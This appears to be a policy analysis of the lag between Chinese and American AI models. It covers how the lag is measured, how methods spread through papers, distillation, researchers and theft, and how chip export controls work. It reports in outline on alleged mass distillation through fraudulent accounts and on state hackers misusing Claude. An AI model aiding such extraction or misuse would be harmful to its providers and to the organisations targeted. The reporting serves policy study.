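Rankings based on users' preferences have a similar problem. Heffernan reports that the top American model scored 1,503 on one such ranking in March and the top Chinese model 1,464, a gap of 2.7 per cent. The percentage means very little because these rankings have no natural zero. Under their usual formula, a 39-point lead means users would prefer the American model about 56 per cent of the time.

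### Estimates of the lag in months

When researchers express a gap in months, they usually count how long ago the leader reached the follower's present level. The commentator scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calls this the backward-looking gap. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. It would be more useful to a government planning a pause, but it has to be forecast and depends on chips, talent and many other factors.

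Epoch AI calculates the backward-looking gap for every day. It takes the best Chinese score on that day and finds the last date when the best American model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6. No American model had beaten that score by more than a point until 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro with a score of 153.5, so Kimi K2.6 was five months behind at release. The lag grows each day until a better Chinese model comes out, and if none had followed, it would have passed six months by the end of May.

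Other estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. Nearly all the leading Chinese models have open weights and the leading American models are closed, so this now comes close to comparing the two countries. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers hacking skills. Inc. Russia reports the results of tests that NIST, the American standards agency, ran on the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox, used data on how long a task models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla campaigns for open models, so it has some interest in finding a small gap.

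| Source | Comparison | Period or date | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, ECI | 2023 to 2025 | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, ECI | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, ECI | January to May 2026 | 4 |
| NIST | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, overall | April 2026 | About 8 |
| AISI | Open and closed models, cyber tasks | July 2026 | 4 to 7 |
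| Mozilla | Open and closed models, length of task | September 2026 | 4.4 |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, cyber tasks | October 2026 | 6 to 7 |

The 14-month lag dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed OpenAI's GPT-4. All the 2026 figures in the table are between four and eight months, though Tom's Hardware reported in November that the lag might have grown to nine.

AISI ran the most detailed tests. It gave models 70 short hacking problems, ranging from ones a data analyst could solve to ones that need more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, the strongest open model at the time, did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. AISI also had models attack a simulated company network with about 20 machines, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far on this test as a closed model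 released nearly seven months before it. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap in these skills had narrowed.

AISI's July result doesn't necessarily conflict with Epoch AI's longer estimate in October. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen. AISI warned that its July result could not predict whether open models would repeat those jumps. The two organisations also used different tests, so the difference between their figures may not mean the lag grew.

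How far a model lags can depend heavily on the task. DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind on NIST's overall measure but only five months behind on AISI's short problems. On the simulated network, it did worse than a closed model from seven months earlier that had not been at the frontier. But a long attack run cost only about $1.19 with DeepSeek's model, compared with $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with the comparable Anthropic models. A state with little money may get more use from a cheap model that is eight months behind than from an expensive new one.

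### Public tests and private ones

Developers can see the questions in a public benchmark, so they can train on similar ones or, by accident, on the questions themselves. Private benchmarks are harder to prepare for. One comparison covered 17 benchmarks and about 110 cases in which an open model first matched a closed model's earlier score. It found open models four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones.

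This is fairly strong evidence that public tests overstate the abilities of open models. Epoch AI lists the same problem among the limitations of its four-month estimate. The figures from private tests could be somewhat too high, though. Private testers often use outside companies to host open models so that the questions don't leak to the developer, and faulty hosting can lower a model's score. Some of the "private" tests were also only partly private, and the researchers relied on an AI model for many of their initial judgements about which results to include.

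Open models can still do reasonably well on tests that developers are unlikely to have prepared for. When Epoch AI asked models to reason about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, the open models were about seven months behind the closed ones.

The 17-benchmark comparison also found that the lag was shortest around January 2025 and had grown since, whereas AISI found that the lag in hacking was shrinking. Both trends could be real, since developers choose what to work on. But a change of a month or two in any of these estimates is weak evidence of a trend.

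### Why eight points can mean four months or seven

Epoch AI found that open models were on average eight ECI points behind in early 2026. In September it reported that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Dividing one by the other gives:

8 ÷ 14 × 12 = about 7 months

Yet Epoch AI's own comparison of release dates gives four months for the same models and the same period.

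Most of the difference comes from how Epoch AI handles uncertainty. No model's score is exact, because it depends on which benchmarks the model was tested on. Epoch AI therefore redraws the benchmark results at random many times and recalculates every score. It counts an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5 per cent of these redraws. This rule is generous, because an open model can pass while it is still probably worse. When Epoch AI required the best estimate of the open model's score to be higher than the closed model's, the lag rose to six months.

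The remaining month or so probably comes from the way models are released. The frontier jumps when a new model comes out and then stays flat for weeks, so a two-year average pace can be wrong for any particular gap. Epoch AI compares the eight-point gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. At the older pace, eight points would have meant a lag of about 13 months. A follower's lag in months can therefore shrink because the leader has sped up, even if the gap in points stays the same.

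The gap in points between two models can also change over time. In October 2025 Epoch AI described a seven-point gap as similar to the one between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. By May 2026 those two models were less than three points apart in its data, presumably because new results had changed the fit.

The short estimate is safer for a government deciding how long its companies could slow down without losing the lead, because the follower may plausibly be that close. The longer estimate is a better guide to how old a model must be before a follower can reliably match it.

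### What release dates hide

All these estimates compare models that outsiders can test. Leading companies sometimes keep their best models to themselves, for safety or commercial reasons, so the real lead may be larger:

actual lag = measured lag + time the leader holds its model back − time the follower holds its model back

OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but did not release it until April 2025. Kimi K2.5, which came out in January 2026, scored slightly higher than o3. It came nine months after o3's release and 13 months after the announcement, although the version OpenAI announced may have differed from the one it released.

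Chinese developers could withhold models too. They have had less reason to because, as Mladenovic and colleagues argue, a company that is behind gains more from publishing. But a state project that had decided to break an agreement would not publish its best model.

Hidden models affect the two disputes differently. An unreleased American model is reassuring if the concern is that a laggard will catch up, because the laggard is further behind than it looks. The same model is worrying to those concerned about what a leading power might do in secret, because a breach would happen in unreleased work, and the measured lag is almost no guide to how far ahead that work is.

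### What a lag costs in computing power

A follower with older methods can make up for them with more chips. Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency rises about sixfold a year, so that a given level of capability takes a sixth as much computation as it did a year before. Then:

extra computation needed = (yearly gain in efficiency) ^ (months behind ÷ 12)

| Months behind in methods | If efficiency triples each year | If efficiency rises sixfold each year |
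|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.4 times | 1.8 times |
| 7 | 1.9 times | 2.8 times |
| 14 | 3.6 times | 8.1 times |

A developer seven months behind in methods would need about 2.8 times as much computation as the leader to train an equally good model. The middle column uses the slower rate that Scher and colleagues cite for their draft treaty. The estimates are uncertain, and the choice between them matters a good deal for a long lag but not much for a short one.

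China has fewer chips than the United States, though, so it can't easily use more computation to make up for a lag in methods, and the shortage should add to the lag. According to Heffernan, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, calculated that a 16-fold American advantage in training computation should give a lead of about 13 months. If methods improved at Ho and colleagues' rate, they would take even longer, about 19 months, to make up a 16-fold shortage on their own, though a follower whose stock of chips was growing would need less time. The institute put the actual lead at 6.5 months. If these figures are roughly right, something is cancelling half of the disadvantage, and the institute thinks it is distillation.

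Individual models show the same pattern. According to Epoch AI's data, training took 5.8 × 10^24 operations for Kimi K2.5 and 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5, or 11 times as many. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months later and scored only two points lower. If the operations needed for a given score fall sixfold a year, that delay should have reduced them by a factor of about 2.3, which leaves nearly a factor of five unexplained.

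Part of the explanation may be that the estimates for American models are too high. Epoch AI calls its figure for GPT-5 speculative. On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of his company's training runs had typically been too high. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Kaplan says that algorithmic progress has contributed more than computation to the recent growth in models' abilities.

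That makes the final training run a lower barrier than many people had assumed, and Horinger could manage one of that size within weeks. A limit on AI is also harder to enforce by watching only for enormous training runs. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it for the experiments that produce better algorithms. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but the argument is sound, since a laboratory with more chips can find out sooner which ideas work at full scale.

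Better use of data can also substitute for model size. Stanford HAI notes that OLMo 3.1 Think, an American model, roughly matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters because its developers carefully selected its training data.

### Why a short lag does not show that openness caused it

The measurements above don't show that public AI research is the reason Chinese developers are only months behind, because several other explanations fit the measurements equally well.

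Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists three ways a laboratory short of chips can keep up. It can improve its own algorithms and data faster than richer rivals, copy their innovations, or use their models, for example by training on their outputs. Only copying depends much on published research, and a laboratory can also copy what it learns from leaks or people it hires.

The timing is also inconclusive. OpenAI kept most details of GPT-4 secret, and Chinese developers took 14 months to surpass it. OpenAI was also secretive about o1-preview, released in September 2024, but the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 matched it on several benchmarks in just over four months. If American papers were the main reason the lag was short, one would expect it to have grown as American companies published less. However, Chinese laboratories published a lot over the same period and could learn from each other,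 so open research may have helped them even as American companies became more secretive.

The lag between open and closed models is especially easy to misread because it measures how good the best downloadable models are, not how much downloading them helped anyone train a better one. Chinese companies make most of the leading open models, so a short lag may only show that good laboratories have chosen to release their work.

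In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that for a leader thinking of slowing down, the cause of a follower's lag matters more than its length. They divide Chinese capabilities into a homegrown part and a part that comes from the United States. Of two followers that are each seven months behind, one might make its own discoveries at the leader's pace while the other mostly learns from the leader's newest models. If the leader stopped for a year, the first would catch up in about seven months and then overtake it, while the second would slow down almost immediately.

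## How AI know-how reaches followers

A follower can learn from a leader by reading its papers and code, downloading its models, training its own models on their answers, hiring its staff or stealing from it. Of these routes, only the leader's release of papers, code and models counts as openness. Epoch AI argues in *Keeping up with the GPTs* that a route narrows the gap at the frontier only if it helps the follower more than the leader. If both gain equally from a new method, a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power is still at a tenfold disadvantage.

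That test suits a race for first place. It leaves out the access effect that Pilz and colleagues describe, in which cheaper training lets more states develop a dangerous capability even if no state's rank changes.

### A training method that went to China and came back

Unusually detailed reports from the Chinese developer DeepSeek make it possible to trace one method from a leader to a follower. In 2017 OpenAI published proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a way of training a model by trial and error. The model produces an answer, a grader scores it, and training makes better-than-expected answers more likely. Developers who use PPO on language models usually need a second large network to estimate the expected score, which takes a lot of memory and computing power.

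In February 2024 DeepSeek published a cheaper variant, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in a paper on mathematical reasoning. GRPO drops the second network. The model answers the same question many times, and each answer competes with the others:

advantage of an answer = (its score − the group's average score) ÷ the group's standard deviation

Suppose a model attempts a problem 16 times and gets it right four times, scoring 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.7 and each wrong one −0.6. Training then pushes the model towards whatever it did in the four successful attempts.

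DeepSeek used GRPO to train R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025. OpenAI had released its own first reasoning model, o1-preview, four months earlier without explaining how it was trained. DeepSeek got PPO from OpenAI, which published it in 2017, but developed GRPO itself, seven months before o1-preview came out. By selling o1-preview, OpenAI also showed that training a model to reason at length was worth the effort. A ban on American AI papers in 2024 would not have kept PPO, GRPO or that evidence from DeepSeek.

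GRPO then spread from China to the United States, where Nvidia and the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, used it or versions of it to train reasoning models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't disclose their methods, so outsiders can't tell how much they borrow from Chinese papers. But Epoch AI notes that large laboratories still follow the academic literature.

Followers also learn from each other. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, built Kimi K2 with a DeepSeek technique that reduces the memory a model needs to keep track of earlier text. It also used a version of Muon, a training algorithm that the American researcher Keller Jordan and collaborators posted online in late 2024 after trying it on small models. Moonshot did the expensive work of testing Muon on large models. It reported that the algorithm needed about half the usual computation, and published the result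 for everyone, including American companies.

A capable team can also reproduce much of a result from very little published detail. In late 2020 DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, but described its design only in outline. According to Epoch AI, a small academic team built a rival within seven months. The rival scored about 80 per cent on a measure of accuracy, against 90 per cent for AlphaFold 2, and may have used only half as much computation. DeepMind published the full AlphaFold 2 paper on the same day that the academics published theirs. Withholding the details had preserved some of DeepMind's lead in quality for only a short time.

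All of these followers had strong researchers and a fair number of chips. The same papers have been free to read everywhere for years, but no country without laboratories like these has used them to build a frontier model.

### What a downloaded model gives a state that could not train one

Weights are much more useful to such a state. Moonshot introduced Kimi K3 in July 2026 and promised to publish its weights, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. The weights consist of 2.8 trillion numbers, called parameters, which would fill 1.4 terabytes if compressed to half a byte each, a common level. Three standard servers with eight H100 chips each could hold the model and leave some room to run it. At 2025 prices those chips would cost about $750,000, compared with at least $400 million for the chips for a training run of 10^26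 operations.

Armed forces have experimented with downloaded models. Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some of them at the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama into a tool called ChatBIT. They trained it further on about 100,000 military dialogues to answer questions and help with intelligence work. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but Meta had no practical way to enforce them against someone who already had the file.

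Meta replied that one outdated American model was irrelevant when China was investing so heavily in its own AI. The company had an interest in saying so, but it was probably right in this case. The Llama version had only 13 billion parameters and was more than a year old when the researchers published their paper. Chinese companies already had better models, so China gained less from Llama than a state with no models of its own would have. A research paper also doesn't prove that any unit used the tool. ChatBIT is good evidence that a licence won't keep a model away from an army, but not that Llama made the Chinese army stronger.

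A state can also use a closed model without having its weights. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a hacking group that Anthropic links to Russian state espionage. The group used Claude to automate much of its work against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Russia is far behind in AI, so this is a case of a lagging state using a capability it couldn't build. Anthropic noticed the group and disrupted its operation, which no company could have done if the group had been running a downloaded model on its own machines.

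A state that depends on downloaded weights has to wait for someone else to release the next model, but weights can also help a developer that trains its own. In 2023 the Chinese company 01.AI adopted Llama's architecture for its Yi models, although it trained them from scratch. A developer can also train its own model on a downloaded model's answers, and nobody can stop it by suspending an account.

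China now makes most of the leading open-weight models. By Epoch AI's measure, the leading open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones this year. A state far behind in AI that wanted a capable model would probably download a Chinese one, whether or not American companies released theirs.

### How much distillation can transfer

Distillation works well enough that nearly every large developer does it with its own models. DeepSeek provided a useful demonstration when it trained several small models on about 800,000 examples from R1. Epoch AI compares the results on competition mathematics (AIME and MATH) and graduate-level science (GPQA):

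| Model | Parameters in use at a time | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Large student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Medium student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Small student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Even the medium student comes close to its teacher on MATH, but it scores more than 20 points below it on GPQA. Judging by the MATH score alone would therefore give the false impression that distillation had copied nearly everything. Epoch AI suspects that distilled models are often better at popular tests than at general work, which may be one reason open models do worse on private benchmarks.

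Distillation also can't replace all of a follower's own training. To reason well across many kinds of tasks, a model usually has to learn from its own trial and error on a large scale. The follower must build the practice tasks and pay for the chips.

### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract Claude's abilities (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the developers allegedly went through resellers. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*, Anthropic told two American senators in June that Alibaba had run a larger campaign, with 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks. By September it had named at least seven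 Chinese laboratories. The later figures in this table come from Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026).

| Developer | Anthropic's report | Exchanges with Claude | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | February | Over 13 million | Up to February 2026 |
| Moonshot | February | Over 3.4 million | Up to February 2026 |
| DeepSeek | February | Over 150,000 | Up to February 2026 |
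| Alibaba | September | Over 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot | September | Over 23 million | May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | September | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | September | Over 3.4 million | June and July 2026 |

These volumes are large enough to matter. DeepSeek's 800,000 examples came to about 4 billion tokens, the short pieces of words that models read and write. Epoch AI assumes 10,000 tokens per exchange, which would give MiniMax at least 100 billion. At that rate, DeepSeek's exchanges in the February report would come to only 1.5 billion tokens, which is not much for a company supposedly dependent on Claude, but its exchanges in July would come to about 120 billion.

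Not every exchange was a training example, though. Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly forwarded some of its customers' questions to Claude and passed off the answers as Kimi's, and that Alibaba also used Claude as a research assistant. These uses help a follower too, but the number of exchanges doesn't measure how much any model learned.

The American government went further on 8 September. Its signals intelligence agency (NSA), its cyber defence agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of taking billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy.

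Some of the dates in the case against DeepSeek don't fit. The agencies list 12 American models that they say DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. At least eight of the 12 came out after R1, and three of them, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out after mid-2025. The agencies may have meant the updated versions of R1 and V3 that DeepSeek published later. But none of the eight could have been used to train the original R1, the model that convinced many people China had caught up. The agencies also count GPT-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot distilled, although OpenAI had released that model's weights for anyone to use.

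Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable model to build Kimi K3. According to The Insider, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research found that K3 called itself Claude in a significant share of its answers. Distillation could explain this, but a model could also pick up the habit from the many Claude conversations on the web. In *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026), researchers object that the evidence is lacking, and some point to K3's technical innovations. Kratsios also said that Moonshot had obtained restricted Nvidia chips. If so, the extra computing power would explain part of K3's success without distillation.

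The accused companies have said little. Shepard (2026) reported in *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* that none of the six immediately replied to the September advisory, and Moonshot later declined to comment. The three that Anthropic named in February had not replied when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. DeepSeek's researchers had addressed one charge earlier, telling reviewers of their R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025, that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the underlying model had learned from web pages, some of which contain AI-written text.

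China's commerce ministry answered on the companies' behalf, calling the advisory groundless and describing distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, according to Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. The ministry has a point about American companies, since Elon Musk has admitted that xAI trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, according to Moon (2026), in *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’* reports that in July China had also accused American developers of training on Chinese models. Neither country's law clearly defines distillation, according to a compliance specialist cited in Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026), so the law offers little help in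 settling who is right.

Even so, large-scale distillation very likely took place. Anthropic traced some accounts to particular researchers. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, notes that Google has reported similar attempts to copy its Gemini models, and that Microsoft saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data from OpenAI's service in 2024. All three companies compete with the Chinese developers, but the same pattern appears in separate systems.

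The claim that distillation is the core of Chinese AI development is much weaker. The agencies infer it from the scale and sophistication of the distillation campaigns, which show how much Chinese companies wanted the data but not how well they would have done without it. Toner (2026), testifying to a US Senate committee in April, said that several other factors were at least as important and that Chinese researchers were innovative. Kratsios himself had written that month that distilled models do not match the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

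### Researchers who return and researchers who stay

People carry the tacit knowledge that papers leave out. Two prominent researchers who returned to China from the United States are Yang Zhilin, who runs Moonshot, and Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist. They brought back different knowledge. Yang finished a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in 2019, before large language models became an industry, while Yao worked at OpenAI until 2025 and saw recent frontier research firsthand.

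Such cases are exceptions if 87 in 100 researchers stayed, as Qian reports. That figure comes from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, which tracked researchers whose papers a leading AI conference accepted in 2019. At most 13 in 100 went to China over six years, or about 2 per cent a year. Researchers from China made up 35.7 per cent of the top AI researchers in the United States in 2025, according to another figure Qian cites. On balance, movement between the two countries has helped the leader, the United States.

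Pay gives people a reason to stay, though Epoch AI finds a smaller gap among junior researchers than Qian's eightfold estimate. It puts their pay at about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. After adjusting for the cost of living, the American salaries are about twice as high. The estimates may differ because of senior staff, for whom American companies have been bidding enormous sums.

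Averages like these could still miss how much one person can pass on. Someone who knows which of 50 ideas worked in a large training run could save a rival months of experiments. The Carnegie study also followed people who were already publishing in 2019, not the smaller group who later worked on frontier models. But China doesn't depend on returnees. A 2025 study by Stanford University's Hoover Institution found that more than half of the researchers named on DeepSeek's main papers had never studied or worked abroad.

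### What courts have established about theft

In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. Ding had copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to a personal account in 2022 and 2023 while working with Chinese technology companies. The documents described Google's AI chips and the systems that link thousands of them into one supercomputer. Google doesn't publish this kind of knowledge, and a country making its own chips would want it. The jury did not have to decide whether any Chinese project had benefited from the documents.

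The Ding case involved documents, not a trained model. Model weights have leaked too, though not through spying. In January 2024 the French developer Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had put a compressed copy of an older model online. Public evidence that a state has taken a frontier model's weights is much harder to find. Toner and Mahmood, who testified to Congress in the same month, described a danger more than a record of successful thefts. Toner told senators that American companies are vulnerable to hackers and insiders, and Mahmood told a House committee that China has long used economic theft and espionage.

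The lack of public cases is only mildly reassuring, as it is with secret weapons programmes. A government that discovered a theft might keep quiet to protect its sources, and the cases that reach court mostly involve people like Ding, who leave evidence at work.

### How much of the catching up comes from open research

Nobody has measured how much of Chinese progress comes from open research and how much from distillation, hired staff, theft or independent discovery. These shares would be hard to measure. R1 combined a method descended from an OpenAI paper, DeepSeek's own improvement to it, the example of a closed product and possibly some distilled data. Removing any one of these might have delayed R1 by months or hardly at all, and the separate delays couldn't simply be added together, because DeepSeek would have relied more on whatever remained.

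Epoch AI considers whether these channels could make up for a tenfold shortage of computing power. It doubts that followers discover methods faster than leaders do, since testing ideas takes chips. It also doubts that copying methods is enough. Even a follower that understood a new model on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for its own training run, and the leader would keep advancing during that time. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs, which they wouldn't need to do if they could simply copy what worked.

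Distillation looks like the largest single contribution in that analysis. Epoch AI's guess, which it describes as weak, is that distillation narrows a tenfold gap several times without closing it. Because the factors multiply, the share of the shortage it covers is:

share covered = log(saving from distillation) ÷ log(shortage of computing power)

If distillation cut the computation a follower needs to a third, it would cover 48 per cent of a tenfold shortage; a cut to a fifth would cover 70 per cent. The follower would have to make up the rest with its own discoveries, other people's papers and new staff, or remain behind. These figures are illustrations based on a guess, but they are consistent with open research mattering without being the main reason that China is close.

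The balance may also be changing as developers put more of their computing power into post-training. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training took about 5 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power in early 2024 and will take 55 per cent by late 2026. A model's answers reveal a good deal about its post-training, so distillation now gives followers access to the results of a larger share of leaders' computing. However, much of the computing power used in post-training goes on large-scale trial and error that followers still have to do themselves.

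Leading laboratories have become more secretive, but their followers do not seem to have slowed, which is evidence against recent papers being the main way know-how reaches them. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle in which one laboratory jumps ahead and the others work out what it did. It finds that in each new generation, open models have taken half as long to catch up as in the one before. This result depends on where SemiAnalysis draws the line between generations and on the benchmarks it chose.

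The case that older open research mattered is stronger. Chinese and American models are both based on the transformer, which Google published in 2017. Epoch AI's test doesn't count that paper as a source of catch-up because both sides use it, but without the paper China might have started years later. No restriction can take that knowledge back, so the useful question for policy is how much the next paper would help. For a state that is only slightly behind, it would probably help much less than everything published so far.

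A state far behind the leaders gets its know-how differently, and downloading weights remains its easiest route. It could use distillation in principle, but it would need chips and a model of its own to train. According to Caixin Global, OpenAI told the House of Representatives in February that most of the distillation attempts it saw came from China, with occasional traces from Russia. Such a state also has few researchers working in rival countries whom it could lure home.

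## What happened when access was restricted

American officials and companies have been closing some of these routes since 2022, and China has begun to close some of its own. Each restriction is a rough natural experiment, because followers who needed a route should slow down when they lose it. But several restrictions overlapped, and nobody knows how fast Chinese developers would have moved without them.

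### Four years of leaky chip controls

The United States began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. BIS, the Commerce Department bureau in charge of export controls, says the aim is to limit China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to make chips that matter for military advantage.

Some experts thought at the time that the United States was at least three years ahead. According to Chow's *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (2026), the lead then shrank to months, and in July 2026 it seemed to be down to weeks after Moonshot and Alibaba released new models. Critics take this as a sign that the controls failed. In an article for the think tank CEPA, Elly Rostoum argues that the controls gain American companies a few years at most.

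A shrinking lead doesn't show that the controls had no effect, because China might have caught up sooner with more chips. The initial figure of three years was also a guess, and the later figure of "weeks" was a reaction to a few days of releases. Most measurements this year have put the lag at four to eight months.

Still, the controls have done less than many people expected. In *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*, Lambert (2026) calculates that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 came out 204 days after Claude Opus 4.5, the closed model he thinks it matched as a coding agent. He had expected the gap to grow as American laboratories added computing power, and was surprised that it hadn't.

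One reason may be that the controls had large gaps. Smugglers may have supplied about a third of China's AI computing power, and Chinese companies could legally rent chips in other countries. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had advised that export rules did not cover renting out computing power, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. Because the restriction was leaky, the record from 2022 to late 2026 does not show what China could do without American chips.

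DeepSeek came closer to testing that in 2025. Its R2 model had been expected in May but was still unreleased in August. eWeek's *DeepSeek’s AI Model Launch Delayed Due to Chip Struggles* reports that Chinese authorities had urged DeepSeek to train on Huawei's chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but the team never completed a successful training run on them. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for running the finished model.

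This is good evidence that Huawei's chips were a poor substitute for Nvidia's in 2025. It is weaker evidence about American policy, because Beijing's request was the immediate cause of the delay and DeepSeek could go back to the Nvidia chips it had. China lost less than DeepSeek did, because Alibaba and Moonshot released strong models in the meantime.

### The November rule on rented chips

On 19 November 2026 the United States closed much of the rental loophole. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that a supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a company based in China more than a set amount of computing power. The rule also covers companies with a Chinese parent. Data centres that share work are counted together towards the limit. The rule can also apply to chips already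 installed abroad if the data centre starts using them to give such companies more computing power than the limit.

The threshold is roughly 750 H100s, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. If 12,000 to 35,000 H100s need 100 days to perform 10^26 operations, 750 would need between four and 13 years. A developer could still rent enough for experiments, but not for a frontier training run.

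The rule had some effects quickly. Moonshot reportedly dropped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's newest chips through an Indonesian data centre, and Tom's Hardware reports spare computing capacity in the region. Moonshot also searched harder for chips to rent in Europe, although the rule applies there too.

The effect on models will take longer to appear. A person who knows Moonshot's operations told Reuters that the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to 12 or more if it lost all its overseas computing power. Moonshot's last three major releases came in July, January and July, so Kimi K4 would then come out around the middle of 2027, about half a year later than at its usual pace.

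That estimate does not apply to all of China, because Moonshot is unusually dependent on foreign data centres. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), the consultant Paul Triolo says that Alibaba also relies heavily on them, but that other developers train on a mixture of Nvidia and Chinese chips.

Zhipu's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, is already late. Tom's Hardware attributes the delay to reduced access to chips, but a Reuters source blamed part of it on better safeguards against distillation. The same source said the chip rule could push the release into 2027. The order of events makes the Reuters source's account more likely.

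| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 August 2026 | Anthropic begins limiting what new accounts can do with Claude's hidden reasoning |
| Early September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra, which becomes a leading target for distillation |
| 12 October | Anthropic reports that distillers are collecting far less data |
| 19 November | The rule on rented chips takes effect |
| 20 November | OpenAI reports much stronger protection in GPT-6.2 Astra |
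| End of November | Zhipu has still not released GLM-5.5, which it had planned for that month |
| 17 February 2027 | Deadline for some existing suppliers to get permission to continue |

The rule took effect on 19 November and gives some suppliers until February to comply. It is very unlikely to have delayed a model due that November, because training for a model with about three trillion parameters must have started long before the rule took effect.

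### Where "nine months" came from

The November reports that China might fall nine months behind come from a single source. SBS's *우리는 끝났다"…미국의 칩·토큰 차단에 중국 AI 개발 정체*, a South Korean summary of reporting by The Information, says that someone described an internal DeepSeek estimate. The gap, now three to six months, could grow to nine by that estimate if American companies blocked distillation completely.

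Nine months is therefore a forecast for something that has not happened, but it implies that people at DeepSeek think distillation shortens the lag by three to six months. That is roughly compatible with ChinaTalk's estimate that Chinese developers gain about seven months in total by following American work closely. If DeepSeek's figures are right, a complete block on distillation would let American companies slow down for three to six months longer than they could today without losing first place.

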